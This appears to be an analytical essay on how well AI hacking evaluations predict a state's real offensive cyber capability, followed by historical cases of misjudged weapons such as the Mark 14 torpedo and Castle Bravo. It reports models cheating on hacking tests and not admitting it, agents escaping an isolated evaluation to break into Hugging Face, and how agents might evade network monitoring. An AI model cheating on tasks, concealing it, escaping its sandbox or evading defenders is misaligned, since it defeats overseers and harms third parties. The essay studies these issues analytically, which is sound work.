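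AISI has looked for such behaviour in its own hacking tests and found that every model it checked tried to cheat, meaning it took actions outside the scope of the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. These rates are the share of runs in which a model cheated, not the share of successes that were false. CAISI counted false successes on Cybench and found that models had solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of logs.

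So the effect on an average score may be small. The effect on a horizon could be much larger, because a horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks, and one leaked flag can turn an unsolved task into a solved one. Fixing a benchmark can also change the average noticeably. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell after the developers closed two loopholes in CVE-Bench, a benchmark built from real software flaws.

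A tester can catch much of this by reading the record of each run. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that the pass rate alone won't reveal it, because it shows what a model achieved but not how. Asking the model is no substitute, because the models in AISI's study did not reliably admit to cheating. Suppose Arland finds that in three of its agent's twelve successes, the agent used a password that an engineer had left in a test file. Counting those three as failures lowers the score from 30 to 22.5 per cent. This is cautious, because the agent might have got in without the password. But careless people leave passwords on real networks too, and finding them is a useful skill for an intruder. Whether the three successes should count therefore depends on what Arland wants to know. They are some evidence that the agent can break into a railway with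 poor security, but not that it can exploit the flaw the engineers planted.

Feedback on whether an attempt has succeeded also inflates scores, though less obviously. In the hacking tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the software told the model whether it had completed the task, so it knew when to stop and when to try something else. They did not run those tests without this feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, letting models answer repeatedly added 25 points when they learned whether each answer was right and 9 points when they didn't. The difference may be smaller in hacking, since an intruder can often see whether an attempt to gain access has worked. Feedback would matter more if the aim were to disable equipment that the agent couldn't observe.

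Luck can also push a score above the true rate, even with no leaks or hints. Arland's twelve successes in forty attempts give a best estimate of 30 per cent, but the lower limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 18 per cent. The problem gets worse when a team tries many methods and reports the best. If Arland tested twenty scaffolds ten times each, and every one had a true success rate of 30 per cent, the chance that at least one would score 60 per cent or more is about 62 per cent. Arland should run the winning scaffold again before it believes the result. When McFadyen and colleagues compared which tasks each model could reach, they used a simpler precaution against flukes, counting a task only if the model had solved it in at least two of five attempts.

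Finally, a lower bound applies only to the model that was tested. AISI found that newer models did better than their predecessors overall but worse on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite. If Arland's supplier replaces the model, the old score is no longer a lower bound for any particular task.

### What could support an upper bound

A government also needs to know what it cannot do, if only to avoid making threats it couldn't carry out. The most direct evidence of a limit would be a capability curve that levels off. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that performance levelled off at some token budget for models from every release period it covers, but that the largest useful budget grew from one period to the next. The budget at which last year's model stopped improving is therefore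 a poor guide to how many tokens this year's model can use. Slowing gains also don't show that a system has reached its limit. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, though with smaller gains at the larger budgets.

A flat curve can also be an artefact of how the agent spends its tokens. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from letting a single attempt run longer. When they split the same total budget into ten separate attempts and kept the best, the share of cases with a passing answer rose from 50 to 78 per cent. On SWE-Bench Pro the same change added only 3 points. No one could have told from the flat curves alone that HealthBench had so much more room for improvement than SWE-Bench Pro.

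AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets". A tester would raise the budget until a further increase no longer helped the model complete harder tasks, and would treat failures as evidence of inability only from that point on. This would distinguish a weak model from a test that ended too soon, at least with the scaffold in use. Irregular suggests watching the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The lowest point is a sensible budget for a company that wants value for money, but a state with one target may want to spend more. If a $2 run succeeds 10 per cent of the time and a $10 run 25 per cent, the cost per success is $20 for the cheaper runs and $40 for the more expensive ones, but a commander who expects only one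 chance at the railway will pay $10 for the better odds.

Forecasting the results of long runs from short ones would take even less compute. AISI is working on this too, and its March finding suggests a simple method, which is to assume that each doubling of tokens adds the same number of percentage points. In AISI's hypothetical example, a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so 100 million tokens should bring it to around 35 per cent. But the gains can't stay constant indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, and the gains in *When Agents Slow Down* shrank well before the end.

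*EdgeBench* (2026) fits a curve with an explicit ceiling to the progress of agents on 134 tasks. Such a curve can take the form

*S(t)* = *S*ₘₐₓ / (1 + (*t*ₘᵢ𝒹 / *t*)^*β*),

where *S*ₘₐₓ is the ceiling, *t*ₘᵢ𝒹 is the time at which the agent gets halfway there and *β* sets how abruptly it improves. The curve fitted the averages well, while individual tasks varied a great deal. That is discouraging for a state interested in one target.

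It may also be hard to estimate the ceiling from early results. If tokens replace time and *β* is 1, a model with a ceiling of 40 per cent and a halfway point of 20 million tokens would score 8.0 per cent at 5 million tokens. A model with a ceiling of 80 per cent and a halfway point of 40 million would score 8.9 per cent. Arland would need thousands of runs to tell them apart at that budget, yet at 100 million tokens they would score 33 and 57 per cent. Tests can closely estimate the ceiling only once the curve has begun to bend, and by then the tester has paid for many of the long runs that the forecast was meant to replace.

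Other forecasting work bears on the problem less directly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predicted rare outputs across up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested, but they studied unwanted behaviour rather than hacking skill. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted that at the start of 2026 agents with little elicitation would score 54 per cent on a programming benchmark and the best agents would score 87 per cent. They warned that these forecasts might be too low because they left out recent gains from test-time compute.

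Barnett and Thiergart are right that no test can prove a limit on attainable capability. Failures still provide evidence of varying strength, and a model that fails easy tasks under many scaffolds and large budgets is very probably a poor hacker. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument needs a premise about how much better others might be at eliciting those capabilities. For a safety institute, "others" includes anyone who might get hold of the model.

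Arland's cyber command has an easier question to answer, because it wants to know what its own six operators can do this month with their current scaffold, and it can test that directly. If they fail all 300 attempts with the tools and budget they would use in a real operation, their success rate on the practice network is probably below 1 per cent, even if someone else has a better scaffold. This limit stops holding once they adopt that scaffold or the supplier updates the model, and it applies to the practice network, not the railway.

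## From a test score to a usable operation against a real target

A practice network spares Arland's operators some of the hardest parts of the job. To stop real trains, they first have to get into the railway's network. The agent then has to reach the right server, the night shift has to miss it for long enough, and control of the server has to be enough to stop the trains. Let *a*, *s*, *u* and *e* be the chances of these four things, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have gone well. The chance that the operation works is then

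*a* × *s* × *u* × *e*.

Arland's test estimated only *s*, at 30 per cent. If *a* is 70 per cent, *u* is 60 per cent and *e* is 80 per cent, the operation has a 10 per cent chance of success, which is Arland's usable capability against the railway. The best possible elicitation would raise *s* to 85 per cent, but the operation's chance of success to only 29 per cent. Even an agent that never failed on the range would give Arland only a 34 per cent chance, unless it was also better at getting in, staying hidden or controlling the trains.

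### AISI's two ranges

AISI has built cyber ranges that test whole attacks. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The other, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Using all of them cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

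At the end of March 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that no public model had completed a simulated attack of this kind from start to finish. Within weeks, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI then tested a later version of the model, which succeeded in six of ten, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three. The most recent results are in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), updated in August.

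| Model on The Last Ones | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, summer 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which planned to release its weights for download. A state that cannot access the leading American models may therefore still have an agent that occasionally completes the range. In June, the best downloadable model, GLM-5.2, had reached only step 11 on average.

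Whether occasional success is useful depends on the purpose of the operation. An agent that stops at step 22 may already have found documents worth stealing, so average progress is informative for espionage. Sabotage usually requires the last steps too, so the completion rate is a better guide. The agent also had ten fresh starts on the range, but may get only one against a real railway.

Failures on a cyber range are easy to misread. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both failed Cooling Tower at first, but they got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lie in front of the control system, so the failures were weak evidence about their skill with industrial equipment. The later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts. A stalled run on The Last Ones is also ambiguous. AISI points out that the model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or may be unable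 to keep a long plan going. A cyber command would want to know which, since a better scaffold might fix poor planning but do little for missing skill.

Both ranges are easier than a real network. The agent starts with access to the network, faces no human defenders or defensive tools, and isn't penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The Last Ones also contains a route that its builders put there, whereas operators on a real network may spend weeks looking for one that doesn't exist. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, and said it would build ranges with active monitoring and people responding to incidents.

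### What defenders would change

A small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose a model completes an undefended 32-step range 65 per cent of the time. If defenders had a 2 per cent chance of detecting and removing it at each step, it would get through all 32 steps unnoticed 52 per cent of the time (0.98³²), and its success rate would fall to about 34 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance at each step, its success rate would be about 13 per cent.

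That calculation assumes that the agent behaves as it did on the range, where it was not penalized for making noise. An agent told to stay quiet might do considerably better, or it might work so cautiously that it never finishes.

The limited evidence suggests that a defender with good monitoring can easily spot current agents. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the NCSC's view in March that models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, though stronger models have appeared since. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading systems on a set of academic ranges that include defences on individual machines. The systems could alter their attack code to get past those defences but still left warning signals. They also missed hidden parts of the target, and their results varied a lot from one run to the next.

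AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives a closer look at detection, because the target was a working system. AISI's staff ran several models against a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, with the same defences as the live one. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route for under £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI does not report whether anyone would have acted on those alerts in time.

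For Arland, *u* may thus depend heavily on which monitoring product the railway bought. The command can't learn that from another hundred runs on the practice network, but it might learn it from a spy.

Developers and testers have also moved towards harder targets. Irregular built its FrontierCyber suite from real systems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claims that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This claim should be taken seriously, since OpenAI had little commercial reason to make its model sound dangerous to regulators. But a state has to supply the tools and access itself, and Astra failed most of Irregular's challenges.

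### Knowledge of the target and control of the effect

An attacker who controls a machine still has to know what to do with it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes some of the roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing and ransomware. In the handful that reached machinery, the outcome depended on whether the attackers understood the equipment. At an Israeli food producer, they understood it well enough to change a refrigeration plant's settings in a way that destroyed its compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

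ZionSiphon, a malicious program aimed at Israeli water plants, is the opposite case. It was supposed to check that it had reached the right kind of target before acting, but a logic error in that check made it delete itself instead. The part that spread the program between computers worked, but the part meant to cause damage was unfinished. If its developers had never run it on a matching plant, they may not have known that it would fail.

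AI models could narrow this gap, since they can explain how a compressor works to someone who has never seen one, and the later Mythos Preview did complete Cooling Tower. But general engineering knowledge doesn't include the details of a particular plant. Arland's agent might understand railway signalling but not know that this railway's signallers can run the trains by telephone for a day. In that case *e* is low however good the agent is. The effect can also be larger than Arland wants, if the same server turns out to control the ventilation in a tunnel.

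Arland would also need its six operators for more than instructing the model. Besides developers and servers, the think tank CIRSD's list of requirements includes experts who know which systems or data to look for, and ways of sifting very large amounts of stolen data. A model can do some of the sifting, but it also creates work. When AISI had models read its platform's source code, they produced more reports of serious flaws than any other method, but many were exaggerated or impossible to exploit. Only experienced engineers who knew the code could sort them, so the approach that was easiest to set up took the most human time.

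The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports much the same from a month of searching UK government software for weaknesses across nine organisations. The teams found 407 weaknesses and spent £13,000 on tokens, and the agents produced candidates far faster than people could check them. In the Centre's experience, how a team organised the work mattered more than which model it used, though this is perhaps less true of a long intrusion than of scanning code, where many recent models perform comparably. The defenders in both British exercises could also check a finding against their own systems or ask a colleague, whereas Arland's operators would have to check it against the railway and risk detection each time.

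### Why access and exploits expire

Even a correct estimate of usable capability soon goes out of date. In *A Matter of Time*, Max Smeets calls cyber weapons transitory because they can cause harm only for a limited period, though the harm itself need not be brief. Unlike a stored artillery shell, which works until it corrodes, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) can stop working whenever the target installs a repair, even if the attacker has made no mistake.

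According to Smeets, how quickly this happens depends on the flaw, the access, the payload (the part of the weapon that does the damage), the attacker and the defender. A software company may repair the flaw, an employee may change the stolen password that gave the attacker access, or the railway may replace the equipment for which Arland designed its payload. A weapon that would work for years against a careless defender will stop working much sooner against one who installs repairs the day they are released.

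An operation that needs several of these pieces at once expires faster than any one of them. Suppose Arland's plan needs one flaw, one password and one piece of equipment to stay unchanged, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of changing in any month. After six months, the chance that all three still work is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40 per cent. Arland can check, but logging in to test the password may alert the railway. If the command doesn't take that risk, it won't know whether the plan still works.

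A state therefore has to keep paying to replace cyber weapons that expire. Smeets argues that this expiry benefits great powers and leads states to structure funding differently than they do for conventional weapons. He also suggests that it may help explain why states have used cyber weapons much less than tools for spying.

AI speeds up both the loss and the replacement of exploits. The British teams repaired every critical weakness they found, and if foreign governments do the same, some of the flaws in Arland's stock will disappear. Models also help attackers write new exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested this on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. When the testers told them where each flaw was, the most capable models produced exploits for an average of 20 of the 41, each able to run any code the attacker chose.

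Access may be harder to replace than exploits. CIRSD argues that a state cannot launch a sophisticated attack within hours or even days unless it has already infiltrated the target, except when the target is among the worst defended. Agents that find flaws in hours may shorten the preparation time. They won't necessarily help with a network that has no connection to the internet, where someone may have to carry a device into the building. If Arland lost its access to the railway on the day of a crisis, it probably couldn't carry out the operation, even with an excellent model.

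### The test on classified American systems

On 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". He said General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, and the military's Cyber Command, had told him this. If accurate, this would be the most impressive result so far against real, well-protected networks.

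An unnamed official later gave the Associated Press a more modest account, published in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

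Warner's account would be evidence about several stages of an operation, from finding a way into a system to searching it, while the official's would be evidence only about the first. Tom's Hardware adds that the test was an authorised internal exercise that paired Mythos with other tools. The journalist behind an earlier report of Warner's remark gave this explanation after people online began to say that the model had "hacked the NSA". The Next Web (2026) notes that the AP's account relies on one anonymous source and that nobody claims an outsider compromised a real system.

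Neither version is clearly more reliable. Warner spoke on the record but second-hand, and the phrase "broke into" may have crept in as the briefing was retold. The official gave more detail but was anonymous, and the administration was then in open dispute with Anthropic over the use of its models. Both say that the model found real flaws in sensitive systems very quickly. The public accounts don't specify how many systems were involved, what access Mythos started with, or whether anyone was trying to stop it.

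Even if Warner was exactly right, the result would apply only partly to a foreign target. A government testing its own networks can give the testers accounts, diagrams and permission to fail. The test could have given US officials a much better idea of *s*, and perhaps of *u*, on networks that resemble a serious adversary's more than any range does, but they could not have learned from it how to get into the adversary's networks.

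### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A month later, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents should have been isolated, and nobody had meant them to attack the company. In August, the research non-profit METR published a *Brief independent investigation*, which put the number of agents at about 1,200. They had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Decoder had described the aim as obtaining a benchmark's solution, but METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

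AISI's published range results could not have shown this, because on those ranges the agent starts inside a purpose-built network that has a route to the end. The agents in July found their own way to a live company outside the exercise. They also cooperated on a far larger scale than the four scaffolds in the study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. If several hundred agents sharing what they learn can do things that one agent cannot, an average over ten separate runs may badly understate what a state could do with the same model and a large budget.

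OpenAI says that Astra took no part in the intrusion. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cyber capability rather than Critical, its top level. The intrusion doesn't prove that rating wrong, because one break-in at a commercial company doesn't meet the threshold for Critical. To reach that level, a model has to produce working exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

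The incident is also weak evidence of how agents would fare against a state target that expects an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion within days, on 16 July. That may not matter to a thief who already has the data, but it would ruin the operation of a state that wants to stay hidden in a railway's network until a crisis. The agents also didn't have to produce a particular effect at a particular time. People heard about this evaluation because the agents got out, while evaluations in which agents tried and failed to reach outside systems don't make the news, so we can't infer a success rate from this one success. Nor could a government count on repeating the intrusion, because no one ordered it and the agents chose the target themselves.

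OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. The company had built the models, set up the evaluation and held the records, so it was in the best position to know what its agents could do. But it found out by investigating a break-in that the victim had already announced.

### Errors in both directions

Arland's 30 per cent estimate could be far too high or far too low. Its *s* might be from 30 to 85 per cent, depending on how good its elicitation gets. Suppose its intelligence service puts *a* between 50 and 90 per cent, *u* between 40 and 80, and *e* between 60 and 100. Multiplying the lowest values gives the operation a 4 per cent chance of success, and multiplying the highest gives 61. These extremes are unlikely, since all four estimates would have to be off in the same direction, but three of them could easily be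 too high at once if the railway is well run.

Whether a test is more likely to understate or overstate a state's real capability depends on the operation. A test with one agent and a modest budget probably understates what a state could steal from a large organisation with many ways in and little monitoring. Deterrent threats tend to involve operations more like shutting down a prepared military network at a set hour, and the same test probably overstates the chance of success in those, because it leaves out most of what would go wrong.

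More runs on the old range would narrow only the estimate of *s*. Arland could learn something about *u* by paying an experienced security team to defend the practice network with the railway's monitoring software, if its spies can find out which software the railway uses. If this fixed *u* at 60 per cent, the possible answers would narrow to between 5 and 46 per cent, which is still too wide a spread for a minister who wants to know whether the trains will stop.

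## Weapons trusted before they were properly tested

Governments badly misjudged their own weapons long before AI. Four cases from the Second World War and the early Cold War show how such mistakes began and why some lasted for years.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's newest submarine torpedo when the country entered the Second World War. Engineers designed it to pass under a ship and explode a few feet below the keel, where armour gave no protection. A secret magnetic exploder was supposed to detect the ship's steel and set off the charge. A second mechanism was meant to set it off if the torpedo hit the hull.

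The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for weapons, believed that pre-war tests had proved the torpedo. Cox (2017) explains in *H-008-3*, an official Navy history, that the Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target in those tests. Each one cost about $160,000 in today's money, and factories made too few. Crews instead fired exercise torpedoes that carried an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. If the torpedo passed under the ship, the Bureau counted a success, although nobody had tested whether it would explode. According to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, the Navy fired two live torpedoes with forerunners of the magnetic exploder at an old submarine in May 1926, and one failed to go off.

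The Mark 14 torpedo turned out to have four serious faults. It ran about ten feet too deep, its magnetic exploder often fired early, and its contact mechanism often failed, especially on a perfect right-angled hit. It also tended to run in a circle, back towards the submarine. The first three faults hid one another. A torpedo that passes well below the hull never tests its contact mechanism, and the captain can't tell whether the depth or the magnetic exploder was to blame. Suppose each of the three faults independently ruined half of all shots. Only one torpedo in eight would work, and fixing the depth fault would raise this to one in four, so a captain would still think he had a bad torpedo.

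Submarine captains were the first to notice the fault. In December 1941 the captain of USS *Sargo* fired twelve torpedoes and hit nothing. The Bureau at first blamed the captains. In the summer of 1942, by which time the Pacific Fleet's submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had torpedoes fired into nets and found that they ran ten or eleven feet too deep. The Naval Submarine League notes that he ran these tests without specific approval, at some risk to his career. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, the Bureau objected to the way his test torpedoes were balanced. Lockwood corrected the balance and got the same result, but the Bureau acknowledged the fault only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, wrote to it.

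The other faults took longer to fix. Nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic exploder asked permission to switch it off, and their superiors refused. Lockwood got that decision reversed only in June 1943. The torpedoes then stopped exploding early, which exposed the faulty contact mechanism, and Lockwood's men confirmed that fault by dropping torpedoes and firing them into cliffs. The Mark 14 became reliable in early 1944, about two years after the first failed patrols. Until then the Navy kept sending submarines out with it and removed some captains from command as incompetent or timid, a charge Cox thinks was fair in some cases.

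### British night bombing before the Butt Report

Early in the Second World War, the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command had little evidence of what its crews had hit beyond their own reports. By 1941 it was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs fell. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's chief scientific adviser, had a civil servant named David Bensusan-Butt compare 633 target photographs with the crews' claims. The photographs dated from 2 June to 25 July 1941, according to Back to Normandy, a website about the war.

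In his report, circulated on 18 August, Butt counted how many of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it.

| Target or conditions | Share within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a generous standard, since a circle of that radius covers about 79 square miles. The figures also leave out aircraft that never claimed to have attacked, so the share of all bombers sent out that met it must have been even lower.

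The report shocked many people, though not necessarily those in the air force who knew how hard it was to find a target at night. The war had gone on for almost two years before anyone measured the problem, and ministers had kept approving raids in the meantime. A year after the report, the air force formed the Pathfinders, squadrons that found the target and marked it with flares for the others. New radio navigation aids helped too.

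Britain continued night bombing after discovering that its bombers could not do their original job, but it changed their targets. From 1942 Bomber Command increasingly attacked industrial areas and the civilians who worked in them, which required less precision than hitting a single factory. Poor accuracy was only one reason for this change.

### The W47 warhead

The W47, the warhead of the American submarine-launched missile Polaris, grew out of a prediction by the physicist Edward Teller. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* recounts that in 1956 he told a Navy-sponsored study that a much lighter one-megaton warhead would be feasible within five years. The W47 entered service in 1960.

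A nuclear warhead contains ordinary explosive, and an accident that sets this off at one point should not start a nuclear explosion, but a 1958 test of the W47 warhead design did start one, equal to about 100 tons of TNT. A moratorium on nuclear tests then began, so the designers could not test a safer version. They added a mechanical safety device instead, according to *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987). Such devices had worked in other weapons, and the designers were confident that this one would too.

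Over time, the device corroded. When inspectors sampled warheads from the stockpile, they found that many could not finish arming and that the number of duds was growing as the warheads aged. The percentages reported are less certain than the existence of the fault. Miller and colleagues say only that it affected "a large fraction" of W47s, while other accounts estimate that 50 to 75 per cent would have failed and that 75 per cent of warheads of the later of the two models were defective in 1966.

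An earlier test had suggested that the W47 warhead worked. In May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile over the Pacific, and its W47 exploded with the full expected yield. But technicians had modified that warhead before the test, so it may not have represented the rest. One success with an unmodified warhead would also have been weak evidence. If half the stockpile were duds, a single test would still succeed half the time, but five randomly chosen warheads would all arm correctly only about 3 per cent of the time.

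Livermore eventually replaced the part of the warhead that starts the nuclear explosion with a design that didn't need the device. Repairs continued after 1966, at least six years after the W47 entered service, and the government kept the warhead in service throughout. Captains had learned that their torpedoes were faulty by using them, but nobody fired a Polaris missile in war, so only an inspection could have found these duds.

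Scientists still disagreed about the lesson in the 1980s. Miller and colleagues argued that no weapon can be "thoroughly tested", because it is impractical to test it under every condition it might meet. In *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, Ray Kidder, also of Livermore, argued that the W47 and two other troubled warheads were not adequately tested before they entered the stockpile. Miller and colleagues were defending a testing programme that their own laboratory ran, which is a reason for some caution about their argument. Both arguments have some merit for the W47. More tests could have produced a safer design from the start, but tests on new warheads in 1960 would not have shown what several years of corrosion would do to the device.

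### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Shrimp at Bikini, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but it produced 15, 2.1 to 2.5 times the prediction, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

Castle Bravo was the first American test of solid hydrogen-bomb fuel made with lithium. Only about 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, the form the designers expected to contribute, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*. They thought the rest, lithium-7, would be inert, but in the explosion it reacted and produced more fuel. An earlier American hydrogen device had used liquid fuel without lithium, so its success could not have exposed the mistake.

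Before the explosion revealed the mistake, officials had relied on the forecast yield of about 5 megatons to position ships, draw an exclusion zone and estimate the fallout, according to Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The yield may not have been the only cause, and *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) also examines the winds. The political consequences lasted much longer than the designers needed to correct their physics, and Los Alamos says the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

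### Why most of the errors were overestimates

Officials overestimated the torpedo, the bombers and the W47, and underestimated Bravo. Four famous failures can't show how common either mistake is. Miller and colleagues come closer to a rate, reporting that about a third of the warhead designs that entered the American stockpile after 1958 needed nuclear tests after deployment to find or fix problems. In three-quarters of those cases, nuclear testing identified the problem.

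The surprising yields they describe were all shortfalls. When scientists tested the W80, a cruise missile warhead, at low temperature just before deployment, it gave a small fraction of the yield expected of its first stage. Non-nuclear tests at the same temperature had not revealed a problem. The list may leave out unexpectedly large yields, which might not have counted as reliability problems. But shortfalls should also be more common, because many things have to go right in sequence in a warhead or torpedo, and one fault can ruin the result. Arland's railway operation also depends on a sequence of steps, so one fault could ruin it too.

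Bravo is more like the elicitation gap, because something the designers had left out of their estimate added to the yield. The Navy's torpedoes are a milder example. Before the Navy had a repair for the contact mechanism, captains got fewer duds from the same torpedoes by aiming for slanting hits instead of square ones. Naval pilots were likewise told to fly low and slowly when dropping the Mark 13, an aerial torpedo, to protect it. Tests after the Battle of Midway showed that this made it hit the water at too flat an angle and damaged it more. By 1944 pilots were dropping it from up to 800 feet at 260 knots, partly because engineers had also strengthened it.

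Underestimating a weapon can also do harm. The people around Bikini were in danger because officials had planned for a weaker bomb. A command that underestimates its AI agent may likewise give it too much freedom, or test it behind barriers it can get through.

### Which reports commanders believed

The Bureau of Ordnance was particularly bad at accepting unwelcome evidence. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, blames the torpedo failures on peacetime economies, excessive secrecy, poor communication between the torpedo station and the fleet, and the Bureau's reluctance to accept good evidence. According to another website, Weapons and Warfare, the station's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. In 1940 the Bureau had also dismissed an accurate intelligence report about a superior Japanese torpedo, partly because it didn't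 believe the Japanese could have built one more advanced than its own.

The refusal to listen also made the Navy's records less reliable. Some captains switched off the magnetic exploder without permission, then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had fired so many torpedoes at each one. Those reports would have misled anyone who later used them to judge how well the torpedo worked.

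Crews also misjudged what their weapons had done. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* reports that American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed to have sunk 211 ships. Japanese records later showed only 109 sinkings, or about thirteen torpedoes for each ship rather than seven. British bomber crews had overclaimed too, and both groups often couldn't see the results of their attacks. The Bureau doubted torpedo captains who correctly reported that their weapon was failing, while Bomber Command had relied on its crews' reports of success. Commanders would have done better to check claims of success more closely and be readier to believe reports of failure.

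The other two cases add little to this pattern. Inspectors found the W47's fault and Livermore acted on it, and nobody could dispute Bravo's yield. But a cyber command could easily repeat the Bureau's mistake. If the office that chose Arland's agent also designs the tests, and operators complain that the agent fails on live networks, the office may conclude that the operators need more training. Arland would be wise to let the operators run their own tests, as Lockwood did. It would also have better records than Lockwood had, because software can log every command an agent gives. Those logs would settle many arguments about what the agent did, but they wouldn't show whether the trains stopped.

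### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The clearest difference is the cost of a test. According to Miller and colleagues, a stockpiled nuclear weapon usually goes through fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime. Ten tests would miss a fault that ruins one shot in ten about 35 per cent of the time. A long hacking run costs AISI about $10 on average. At that price, Arland could run its agent 1,000 times for $10,000 and would almost certainly see such a fault.

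Repeating a test helps only with faults that the test can reveal. The Navy would have learned nothing about its exploder from a thousand more exercise shots with cameras. Similarly, Arland's range has no night shift, so more tests there would not show how a night shift affects an operation.

Using many copies of a weapon also gives less protection against failure than it seems to when every copy has the same weakness, a problem known as common-mode error. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven exploded early and none hit. If each torpedo had had an independent 40 per cent chance of hitting, the chance of all ten missing would have been only 0.6 per cent. Nuclear planners faced the same danger, since radioactive ageing had unexpected effects on seven American warhead designs at once. Copies of an AI model are even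 more alike, because they have identical weights. Different prompts and some randomness will make their actions vary, but if the railway's monitoring system recognises one of Arland's agents, it may well recognise all of them.

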